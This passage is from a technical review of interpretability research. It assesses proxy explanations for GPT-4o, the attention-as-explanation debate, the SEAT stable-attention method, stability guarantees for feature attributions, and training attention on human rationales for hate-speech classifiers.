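The proxy gains 9.5 points over random deletion, about two-thirds of the 14.6 points that GPT-4o's own explanations gain. The team describes the proxy as reaching 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's explanations, but that figure includes what random deletion achieves alone, which is about three-quarters of GPT-4o's performance.

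In the second test, the team added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score.

| Task | Random deletion | Proxy explanations | GPT-4o's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Choosing how a story continues (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

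Here the proxy achieves 93% to 97% of the possible gain over random deletion. The 2e bound may explain why it does better than in the first test. Removing harmful examples requires only the sign of each score, and a harmful example probably has a large effect on any competent model. For compression, the proxy must rank useful examples, many of which may have similar scores.

### When a proxy explanation is adequate

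A proxy is a reasonable choice when the user can test the result on the target model. For example, someone who uses a proxy's explanation to shorten a prompt can run GPT-4o on the shorter prompt and see whether it still works. A poor explanation then wastes some time and money, but does not leave the user with a false belief about GPT-4o.

A proxy can also narrow the search before the target does the final scoring. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to find the passages that influenced a 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers. The small models' leave-one-out scores correlated highly with the large model's on questions that required combining several documents. When the proxy discarded half of the passages, the remaining half contained 90% of the important ones. The large model then scored only the remaining half.

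For a context of 20 passages, this takes 11 queries to the large model instead of 21, and the final scores still come from the large model. But those scores describe the shortened context, so if the proxy discards one of two redundant passages, the other will look more important than it was in the full context. The method also needs the probability of a specific response, which many closed models' APIs do not provide.

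A proxy explanation that hasn't been checked against the target model is safest when one part of the input has a large effect, as in the questions where Qwen 14B and GPT-4o usually had the same top-ranked sentence. Small effects and close rankings are much less reliable.

A proxy explanation is not adequate as the stated reason for an individual decision. A lender that must give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, and a proxy with the same answer may have used different evidence. A proxy also doesn't save money on mistakes that only the target makes, because the second check rejects the proxy in those cases and the user has to pay for the target's own explanation.

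A proxy also cannot show how stable the target's explanations are. Leave-one-out scores from a downloaded Qwen can be the same on every run even if GPT-4o's vary. If OpenAI changed GPT-4o without notice and its answer stayed the same, the proxy explanation would not change either, even if the new model relied on different words.

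## Training attention to resist seeds and small perturbations

The studies so far tested existing models, but a developer can also change the training to make explanations more stable. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), short for Stable and Explainable Attention, does this for attention weights without human labels. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people still treat attention as a guide to what a model focuses on. Researchers have disputed this use of attention since 2019.

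### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute concerns classifiers with a single attention layer near the end. An encoder turns each word t into a vector hₜ, the attention layer gives that vector a weight wₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average Σ wₜhₜ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a large weight on "superb" looks like the reason for a positive label.

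In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, although those two correlated well with each other. They could also shuffle a trained model's attention weights, or search for very different ones, and get almost the same prediction. If a model labels a review positive whichever words get the most attention, the attention weights can hardly explain the label.

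Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first finding but object to how Jain and Wallace use the second. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. A film review in their data averages 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and one output to match. Other weights that produce the same output are bound to exist, but that doesn't mean a model would learn them.

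Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's. They measured the distance between two sets of weights p and q, with average m, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD = ½ Σ pₜ ln(pₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σ qₜ ln(qₜ/mₜ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical attention weights and 0.693 for weights on entirely different words. On film reviews, a model trained to diverge from the original weights reached a JSD of 0.405 with no loss of accuracy, so a model can learn alternative weights. These alternatives seem worse, though. A simple model that saw each word in isolation had an F1 score of 0.905 when it had to use the original weights, but 0.700 when it used weights from a model trained to diverge further.

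Some tasks don't need attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered F1 on a set of news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such tasks are a poor test of whether attention explains anything, because the weights make little difference to the model.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the weights often matter so little. The last step of these classifiers is linear, so the score of the weighted average equals the weighted average of the scores:

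score = Σ wₜsₜ

Here sₜ is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word t. For example, if three words had scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, any attention weights would give a total between 1.9 and 2.1. If the scores were 0.1, 4.0 and −0.2, the total could range from −0.2 to 4.0, depending on the weights. Ordinary models tend towards the first case because the encoder spreads information about the whole text into every word's vector.

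Their remedy is a training penalty (regularisation) that keeps each word's vector close to the embedding it started from. The table shows F1 in percent and how many points it drops when they replace the learned weights.

| Dataset | Training | F1 | Drop, equal weights | Drop, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| | with penalty | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
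| Film-review sentences (SST) | ordinary | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| | with penalty | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| News (AG News) | ordinary | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| | with penalty | 95.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |

The penalty ties predictions much more closely to attention and lowers performance by about one point. Tutek and Šnajder regard this sensitivity to changes in attention as a good sign, because fewer alternative weightings can produce the same prediction, but they do not consider it enough to make attention a reliable explanation.

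### Three conditions

Hu and colleagues address a different problem, that attention changes with the random seed and with slight changes to the input. They look for replacement weights w̃ that meet three conditions on every text x. Below, w is the ordinary attention and y(x, w) is the prediction it produces.

1. The prediction stays close to the original: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ.
2. The top words stay mostly the same: the k highest-weighted words under w̃ and under w overlap by at least a share β.
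3. The prediction tolerates changes in the weights: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every change δ of size R or less.

D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between two predictions. Hu and colleagues write that γ = 0 would make w̃ identical to w, but different weights can give the same prediction, which is why the dispute arose. Instead, the second condition keeps w̃ near the ordinary attention.

The third condition limits how much the prediction can change but not how much the attention can, which is odd for a method meant to give stable explanations. The reasoning is that a new seed or a noisy input acts like noise added to the weights, so a prediction that tolerates any such noise will tolerate both. This argument only supports stable predictions. In the abstract of the published version, Hu and colleagues write that slight perturbations will not change the attention much either, but the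 definition doesn't require this. *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, adds a second definition, SEAT++, to make the interpretation itself more stable.

The third condition is also in tension with Tutek and Šnajder's advice. Hu and colleagues describe an infinite R with α = 0 as the ideal, but a model that met this ideal would make the same prediction whatever the weights were, so its attention would explain nothing. A small R is easier to defend, because a prediction can stay the same under slight changes to the weights and still change when someone shuffles them.

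### How the training works

The conditions become one quantity to minimise, averaged over the training texts:

D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) + λ₂ L(w, w̃)

The maximum is over all changes δ of size R or less. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds w̃ fixed and follows the gradient to find the δ that changes the prediction most, scaling δ back whenever its size exceeds R. The second holds δ fixed and adjusts w̃ to reduce the total.

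L stands in for the overlap of the top words because that overlap is a count, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. L sums |wₜ − w̃ₜ| over the top k words of w and again over the top k words of w̃, then divides the total by 2k. Hu and colleagues set k to 7, λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 1,000. The overlap reached 93% on two of the four datasets. One of these was SST, whose texts average 19 words, so two random sets of seven words would overlap by about 37%.

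### Noise, synonyms and new seeds

The tests used three encoders, each with an attention layer on top: an RNN (a plain recurrent network), a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads in both directions and has a more elaborate memory) and BERT. The four two-class tasks covered film-review sentences, emotions and hate speech. The baselines were ordinary attention and five methods that add perturbations to the word embeddings or the attention weights during training.

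The main test measured how far the attention moved when random noise was added to the embedding of one word. The table gives the JSD on SST for the weakest noise.

| Encoder | Ordinary attention | Best of the five methods | SEAT | F1, ordinary | F1, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.0000003 | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| BiLSTM | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.00000002 | 0.809 | 0.802 |
| BERT | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0000003 | 0.912 | 0.907 |

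Any loss in accuracy from SEAT is too small to detect. Over all twelve combinations of encoder and dataset, its largest loss in F1 against ordinary attention was 0.008, and it gained more often than it lost. Small differences mean little here, because the ordinary RNN's F1 on SST varies from 0.767 to 0.811 between the tables for different noise levels, even though noise in the embeddings can't affect a score measured on clean texts.

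For the seed test, the team trained the RNN several times with different seeds, chose one copy as the base and measured how far the other copies' attention was from the base's. The paper plots the results but gives no summary statistics. SEAT's distances are smaller and less spread out than ordinary attention's on three datasets. In a single example with BERT, "This film is just plain horrible", changing the seed moved ordinary attention by 0.008 and SEAT by 0.0000065.

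The paper does not specify what the SEAT copies were trained to resemble, which matters a great deal. If each copy had its own ordinary attention as a target, it should have inherited most of the variation between seeds. For example, if two ordinary models share four of their top seven words, and each SEAT model differs from its target by about half a word (93% overlap), the two SEAT models can share only about five. If all the copies had the same target, their agreement is unsurprising, and someone who trained a model from scratch with another seed would not get the same agreement.

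In the third test, the team used BERT to replace one to three words with their closest synonyms. Replacing one word shifted ordinary attention by 0.315 to 0.628, and the upper figure is close to the maximum. But the stability figures for SEAT and the five other methods are identical to those for the strongest embedding noise and don't change as more words are replaced, so they probably didn't come from the synonym test.

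### Figures that conflict

The embedding results also have problems. For the BiLSTM on SST at a medium noise level, SEAT's JSD is 0.00000016 in the main table but 0.028 in the ablation table, which shows the effect of leaving out parts of the training objective. By the second figure, SEAT is a modest improvement, with about half the JSD of ordinary attention (0.059). The ablation table's two rows for incomplete versions of SEAT are also identical to the main table's rows for two rival methods.

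The measure of how much predictions changed is unreliable too. Its formula can't give a value above 1, but the values for ordinary attention go above 28. Rescaling doesn't explain this, because some reported values are too low and others too high. In one example, the probability of "negative" fell from 99.9% to 40.8%, which should give 0.591, but the paper reports 0.230. In another, it fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, which should give 0.998, but the paper reports 2.321.

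SEAT's tiny distances may also result from how it was implemented. Fifty times more noise did not increase them for the RNN on the emotion data, and a few are slightly negative, which is impossible for a JSD except through rounding. The RNN's attention apparently did not respond to the noise. The published algorithm updates the weights w̃ directly, whereas one would expect it to update the layer that computes them from the text. If the code did the same and reused the stored weights for the noisy input, the attention could not have changed.

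One missing baseline gives every word equal weight. It would score zero, the best possible score, on all three tests, as would any explanation that never changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that using equal weights on SST lowers F1 by only about 0.01.

### Inherited unfaithfulness

SEAT is designed to keep the same top words as ordinary attention. If the model did not rely on those words, SEAT will mostly highlight the same wrong words more consistently. This is a risk because attention in the Meta study agreed closely across models but was only weakly related to leave-one-out scores.

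Hu and colleagues nevertheless report that SEAT is more faithful. Removing the top words lowered BERT's confidence on SST by 0.003 under ordinary attention and by 0.497 under SEAT. This difference is surprisingly large, since the two sets of words are supposed to be nearly the same. Some of the corresponding figures for the RNN are above 5, although a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

Greater stability also makes it harder for attention weights to resemble ordinary attention. Under the strongest noise, the BiLSTM's ordinary attention on SST moved by 0.258 while SEAT's hardly moved, so SEAT's weights can't have been close to the ordinary ones both before and after the noise was added.

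Neither paper reports a test on a large decoder, and the 2025 version uses the same three encoders. The definition would need some adapting for a decoder, because it assumes that the prediction depends on one weighted average, whereas a decoder has many layers, each with many attention heads. Even in BERT, the vectors that SEAT weights have already passed through twelve layers that mix information between words, so a steady weight on the fifth vector isn't necessarily a steady measure of the fifth word's importance.

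SEAT requires the model's weights and the ability to train it, so a closed model's customers could neither apply it nor check the result.

### Guaranteeing that the label survives

Another line of research offers mathematical guarantees for a different property. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected words, such as the top quarter by SHAP score. The paper calls an explanation stable if the model gives the same label to those words alone as it does when any others are added.

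For the film review "Slow start, superb acting, moving finale", an explanation might be the single word "superb", which alone gives a positive label. If the model labels "slow start superb" negative, the explanation is unstable in this sense. This test is closer to sufficiency, one of the faithfulness tests, than to the kinds of stability discussed so far, and it involves no synonym, new seed or second run. An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Selecting every word trivially passes this test too.

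With n words, of which k are selected, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sets to check, so Xue and colleagues guarantee stability only for up to r added words. They replace the classifier with a smoothed one that deletes words at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the outputs over many such deletions. Revealing one more word can change the output only when the random deletion spares that word. This happens with probability λ, so no class probability can change by more than λ. The gap between the top two classes then shrinks by at most 2λ per added word, and the label is safe for

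r = (probability of the top class − probability of the second) / 2λ

If the smoothed classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the selected words and λ is ¼, r is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one added word. Setting λ to ⅛ with the same probabilities would extend it to three, but the classifier would receive only one word in eight, which tends to make it less accurate. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants it has to use that classifier's predictions.

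*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that every addition leave the label unchanged. It instead defines a stability rate, the share of additions of up to r words that leave the label unchanged. In the film review, there are 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 ways to add up to two of the five other words to "superb". If only "slow start superb" changes the label, the rate is 15/16, or about 94%.

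For longer texts, one can estimate the rate from random additions. Estimating it to within ε with probability 1 − p takes ln(2/p)/(2ε²) samples, whatever the model or the length of the text. For ε = p = 0.1, that is 150. The original classifier needs no smoothing, although Jin and colleagues find that a little smoothing can raise the rate with only a small loss of accuracy. They also use the method to certify that no addition changes the label, but the samples don't prove this. If 22 random additions all leave the label unchanged, one can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of additions would change it, but an untested one still might.

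Both methods work with API-only access because they need only the model's answers to shortened texts. The 2023 method is less practical because every prediction requires a set of calls. The 2025 method keeps the original model and needs about 150 calls per explanation. If the API returns different labels for identical calls, this will affect the measured rate.

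## Training attention to match human rationales

SEAT keeps attention close to a model's ordinary attention, which changes with the random seed. Human annotators can supply a fixed target instead. When they label a text, they can also mark the words they based their decision on (the rationale), and a developer can train a model to attend to those words.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) present a version of this method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They fine-tuned BERT to classify social media posts from the 20,148-post HateXplain dataset as normal, offensive or hate speech. On two of three measures, one attention head then matched the annotators' marks far better than any earlier method had, with little effect on accuracy. The study does not compare explanations between seeds,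 so it is unknown whether they also became more stable.

### One target for every seed

BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and SRA supervises one of these 144 heads. It uses the attention weights of a special token at the start of the text, whose final vector determines the label. Let aᵢ be the weight on token i, and let rᵢ be 1 if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked that token, and 0 otherwise. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

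classification loss + α × (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

The second term applies only to offensive and hateful posts with a rationale. Eilertsen and colleagues set its strength, α, to 10.

The weights add up to 1, so they cannot equal 1 on several marked words at once. To find the best they can do, let k be the number of marked words and s the total attention on them. Expanding the squares gives

Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)² = Σ aᵢ² − 2s + k

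For a given s, the sum of squares is smallest when the marked words share s equally and the unmarked words share the rest equally. The sum is then s²/k + (1 − s)²/(n − k) − 2s + k, which falls as s rises towards 1. The only minimum is therefore at s = 1, where each marked word has a weight of 1/k.

Supervision could stabilise attention because every seed has this same target for a given training text. The table shows the sum of squares for a text with 20 tokens, four of which are marked.

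| Attention | Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)² |
|---|---|
| 0.25 on each marked word | 2.25 |
| 0.40 on one marked word, 0.20 on each of the other three | 2.28 |
| 0.20 on each marked word, 0.20 on one unmarked word | 2.60 |
| 1.00 on one marked word | 3.00 |
| 0.05 on every token | 3.65 |

Moving a fifth of the attention to an unmarked word adds a penalty of 0.35, while splitting attention unevenly among the marked words adds only 0.03. That 0.03 adds 0.015 to the loss once it is divided by 20 tokens and multiplied by 10. Supervision therefore constrains which words get attention much more strongly than how attention is split among them.

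This affects how one measures stability because all the marked words tie for first place at the minimum of the loss, so a tiny difference between two seeds can change the top word. A perfectly supervised model could have a high flip rate even though its set of highlighted words never changed. In one of the paper's examples, SRA put 0.445 of its attention on "all" and 0.394 on "hate", which is close to a tie.

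The argument also applies only to the training texts. Annotators haven't marked new texts, so the model has to predict which words they would choose, and models trained from different seeds can make different predictions.

### Plausibility improves on two measures of three

The study measures plausibility in three ways. IoU F1 counts a match when the Jaccard index between the words the model highlighted and the words annotators marked exceeds 0.5. Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that annotators marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the model highlighted. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses the full ranking of words, without a cutoff.

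| Model, explained by its attention | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no supervision | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| BERT-HateXplain, supervised (2021) | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 |
| Recurrent network, supervised (2021) | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 |

SRA's IoU F1 is 2.4 times that of the best baseline, the supervised recurrent network. But its AUPRC, which measures how well it ranks the words, is slightly below that of BERT with no supervision.

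Highlighting fewer words could explain much of this. Suppose annotators marked five words, and two models rank the same three of them highest. A model that highlights only those three has a Jaccard index of 3/5, which counts as a match, but one that also highlights two unmarked words has an index of 3/7, which does not. SRA highlights relatively few words, with a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579. The paper gives no rule for how much attention a word needs to count as highlighted.

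HateXplain (2021) averaged its annotators' marks, converted the result to weights that add up to 1, and trained attention toward those weights with a cross-entropy loss. This raised the recurrent network's token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506. In BERT, however, supervised attention matched the annotators less well than unsupervised attention on all three measures. The loss has a single minimum, at the target weights, so the BERT result shows that a unique target does not guarantee that attention will get close to it on new texts.

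### Similar scores from different words

SRA's scores varied little over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for IoU F1 and 0.002 for token F1. This doesn't show that the explanations were stable, because two models can get the same score by highlighting different words. If annotators marked five words, the model from one seed might highlight the first three and the model from another the last three. Both would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, close to SRA's averages, but the Jaccard index between the two sets of highlighted words would be only 0.2.

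The paper's supplement does not test stability directly either. It varies α, the layer and the head, and reports average scores for each setting. At α = 10, the attention weights had a correlation of 0.624 with the annotators' marks. If models trained from two seeds deviated from the marks independently, their attention weights would correlate at about 0.624², or 0.39. The actual correlation is probably much higher, because the models are likely to miss many of the same words. Correlating each model's attention with the average of the others', as the UCLouvain group did with LRP scores, would measure it without new training.

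Even perfect agreement across seeds would depend on the particular set of annotations used in training. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained models on two versions of the HateXplain annotations, one with every word marked by any annotator and one with only the words marked by all of them. The choice changed how much supervision helped. For ModernBERT, F1 rose by 22% with the first version and 14% with the second. Supervising attention may therefore make a model somewhat less dependent on the seed but more dependent on the annotators.

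### Whether the model uses the marked words

Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the highlighted words lowered the SRA model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for BERT with ordinary attention, so SRA did no better on comprehensiveness. It did better on sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.057, where lower is better). Each comparison is between two different models, so the scores also reflect differences in the models' confidence.

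A second experiment used 7,000 Portuguese posts and BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT. SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP on an unsupervised BERTimbau, although LIME and SHAP were tested on only a sample of the offensive posts. Over five seeds, SRA's comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.114, against 0.010 for token F1. Models trained with different seeds were about equally good at highlighting the annotators' words, but they seem to have differed a good deal in how much they relied on those words.

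In one English example, a post used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The model correctly labelled it non-offensive, but the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur. That might explain why someone would report the post, but it hardly explains the model's label. Because SRA supervises attention only on offensive and hateful posts, the head may have learned to find words that annotators tend to mark, regardless of the label the model predicts.

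Which head the team trained also made little difference, as each of the 12 heads in the chosen layer reached a token F1 of about 0.65. Raising α from 0 to 100 increased token F1 from 0.122 to 0.678, but accuracy only from 0.684 to 0.700. If almost any head can learn the marks with little effect on predictions, the rest of the network may be working largely as before.

But supervision can change a model's predictions. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same kind of task as ANLI. They supervised three attention heads in the last layer with the loss Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ)², where dᵢ is 1/k for each marked word and 0 for the rest. This loss has the same minimum as SRA's. Averaged over 25 seeds, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on the standard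 test set and from 79.36% to 80.15% on a harder subset.

Stacey and colleagues also trained a control with shuffled targets, which had the same amount of supervision but on the wrong words. It reached 89.50% accuracy on the standard test set, below the model without supervision. The gain therefore depends on which words the annotators marked. With DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, the gain shrank to 0.1 points.

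Higher accuracy does not show that a model relies more on the words annotators marked. Testing this requires an attribution method that was not used in training.

### Other methods see little change

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran this test on film-review sentences. They trained an encoder related to RoBERTa with 15 seeds, supervising one type of attribution, and then compared several others with human rationales. The table gives the AUC, the chance (in percent) that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. ALTI and DecompX follow each word's contribution through the layers.

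| Supervised method | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| input × gradient, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

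Ordinary supervision of top-layer attention more than doubled its AUC. The AUC of ALTI rose by 5.5 points, and that of the other three methods hardly changed. For the methods that were not directly supervised, explanations from a supervised and an unsupervised model generally correlated about as well as explanations from two unsupervised models with different seeds.

The model can satisfy the loss without relying more on the marked words, because the lower layers have already mixed information between words, as with SEAT. In "not a good film", for example, an early layer can copy the effect of "not" into the vector for "good". The top layer can then attend only to "good" while the label still depends on "not". Ferreira and colleagues found that supervision changed the plausibility of attention only in the top layer. SRA supervises the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, so the same could happen there,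 and the layers above it can still attend to other words.

In the strict versions, Ferreira and colleagues minimised the classification loss while holding the explanation loss near the lowest value they could reach. When the target was attention, this still had little effect on the other explanation methods. When the target was rollout, which covers all the layers, the explanations from every method moved closer to the human marks, but F1 fell by more than three points. With input × gradient as the target, F1 on full-length film reviews dropped from 91.0 to 75.8. It seems possible to make a model rely on the marked words, but in this experiment doing so made the model worse at classification.

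Ordinary supervision of attention made performance more consistent across seeds on the full-length reviews, which were not part of the training data. It raised average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 and lowered the standard deviation from 4.4 to 2.4, and fewer seeds produced models that handled these reviews badly. The strict version lost this consistency, with a standard deviation of 4.8. These results concern only performance, because Ferreira and colleagues did not compare the supervised seeds' attributions with one another, although the 15 seeds they trained would have allowed it.

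Kamp and colleagues come closest to measuring whether attributions agree across seeds after supervision, but they compare predicted labels. They fine-tuned two encoders and two decoders, with 110 to 160 million parameters each, on 14 versions of six tasks, using three seeds for each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if models trained from different seeds always predict the same labels and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Supervision raised agreement in 10 of the 14 versions for BERT and in 8 for Pythia, one of the decoders. The changes in kappa ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.06.

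If each rise or fall were a coin toss, 10 or more rises out of 14 would occur about 9% of the time. Kamp and colleagues conclude that supervision does not guarantee more stable predictions. Their largest gain was for BERT on HateXplain, so SRA may have made the labels somewhat more consistent, but these results do not directly measure the explanations.

### Newer hate-speech classifiers

In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) also tested attributions that were not part of the training objective. They gave RoBERTa an extra output that predicts which words of a HateXplain post annotators had marked, then explained the model's labels with integrated gradients and SHAP. Training the extra output appeared to raise AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.58 for integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 for SHAP.

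These gains are small and may not be real. The appendix reports 0.55 and 0.48 for what should be the same model, almost exactly the figures for the model without rationales. The team used a single seed, so a gain of 0.03 may be no larger than the normal variation between training runs.

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried four targets: attention, integrated gradients, input × gradient and LIME. They trained classifiers for HateXplain and for posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. On HateXplain, attention matched the human marks best, with a token F1 of up to 0.60, against 0.22 for LIME. LIME matched them best on the Hinglish posts, scoring 0.45 to attention's 0.21.

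Qureshi and colleagues give no plausibility scores for the classifier trained without rationales, so it is unclear how much the training improved any of the four methods. For LIME, it may have had no effect, because LIME's scores come from a separate regression. If the software treats those scores as fixed numbers, the explanation loss has no gradient and cannot change the model, and the paper does not explain how the gradient passes through LIME. The methods' rankings of the words also agreed poorly. The highest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.45, between attention and input × gradient, while LIME's correlations with the others were near zero or negative.

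### Gains under LIME do not transfer to integrated gradients

An experiment that used no human rationales found a similar separation between methods in large decoders. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, wanted a model's written explanation to depend on the same words of the question as its answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. They calculated one set of attribution scores for the answer and one for each explanation, and measured consistency by the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores.

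The explanations with the highest and lowest correlations became training pairs for direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the rejected text. The 8B model's average correlation on commonsense questions rose from 0.182 to 0.206 with LIME as the attribution method, and from 0.425 to 0.437 with integrated gradients.

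Training with LIME brought little or no improvement under integrated gradients, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. When they had both methods rank the same five explanations, the methods agreed on the best one about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. They call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would give the same figures on average. Training on one method's ranking therefore gave the model almost no information about the other's, so the lack of transfer is unsurprising.

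If a model's LIME scores become steadier after training toward a LIME target, its integrated gradients may still vary as much as before. Testing whether training made the model's explanations more stable therefore requires an attribution method that was not the training target.

### Who can supervise attention

The evidence supports only the claim that rationale supervision can make the supervised attention more plausible with little loss of accuracy. No study here shows that it makes other attributions more stable across seeds. One could test this by training models from several seeds with real rationales, several with shuffled rationales and several with none, then comparing leave-one-out scores within each group. If the models trained on real rationales agreed more in their leave-one-out scores as well as in their attention, supervision would have made the models' behaviour more stable,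 and not just their attention.

Supervising a model's attention, like using SEAT, requires training the model's weights. Anyone with a downloaded model and suitable annotations can do this on a small scale, and Eilertsen and colleagues used a single graphics processor. A closed model's customers could not do it through a fine-tuning service that accepts only example inputs and answers.
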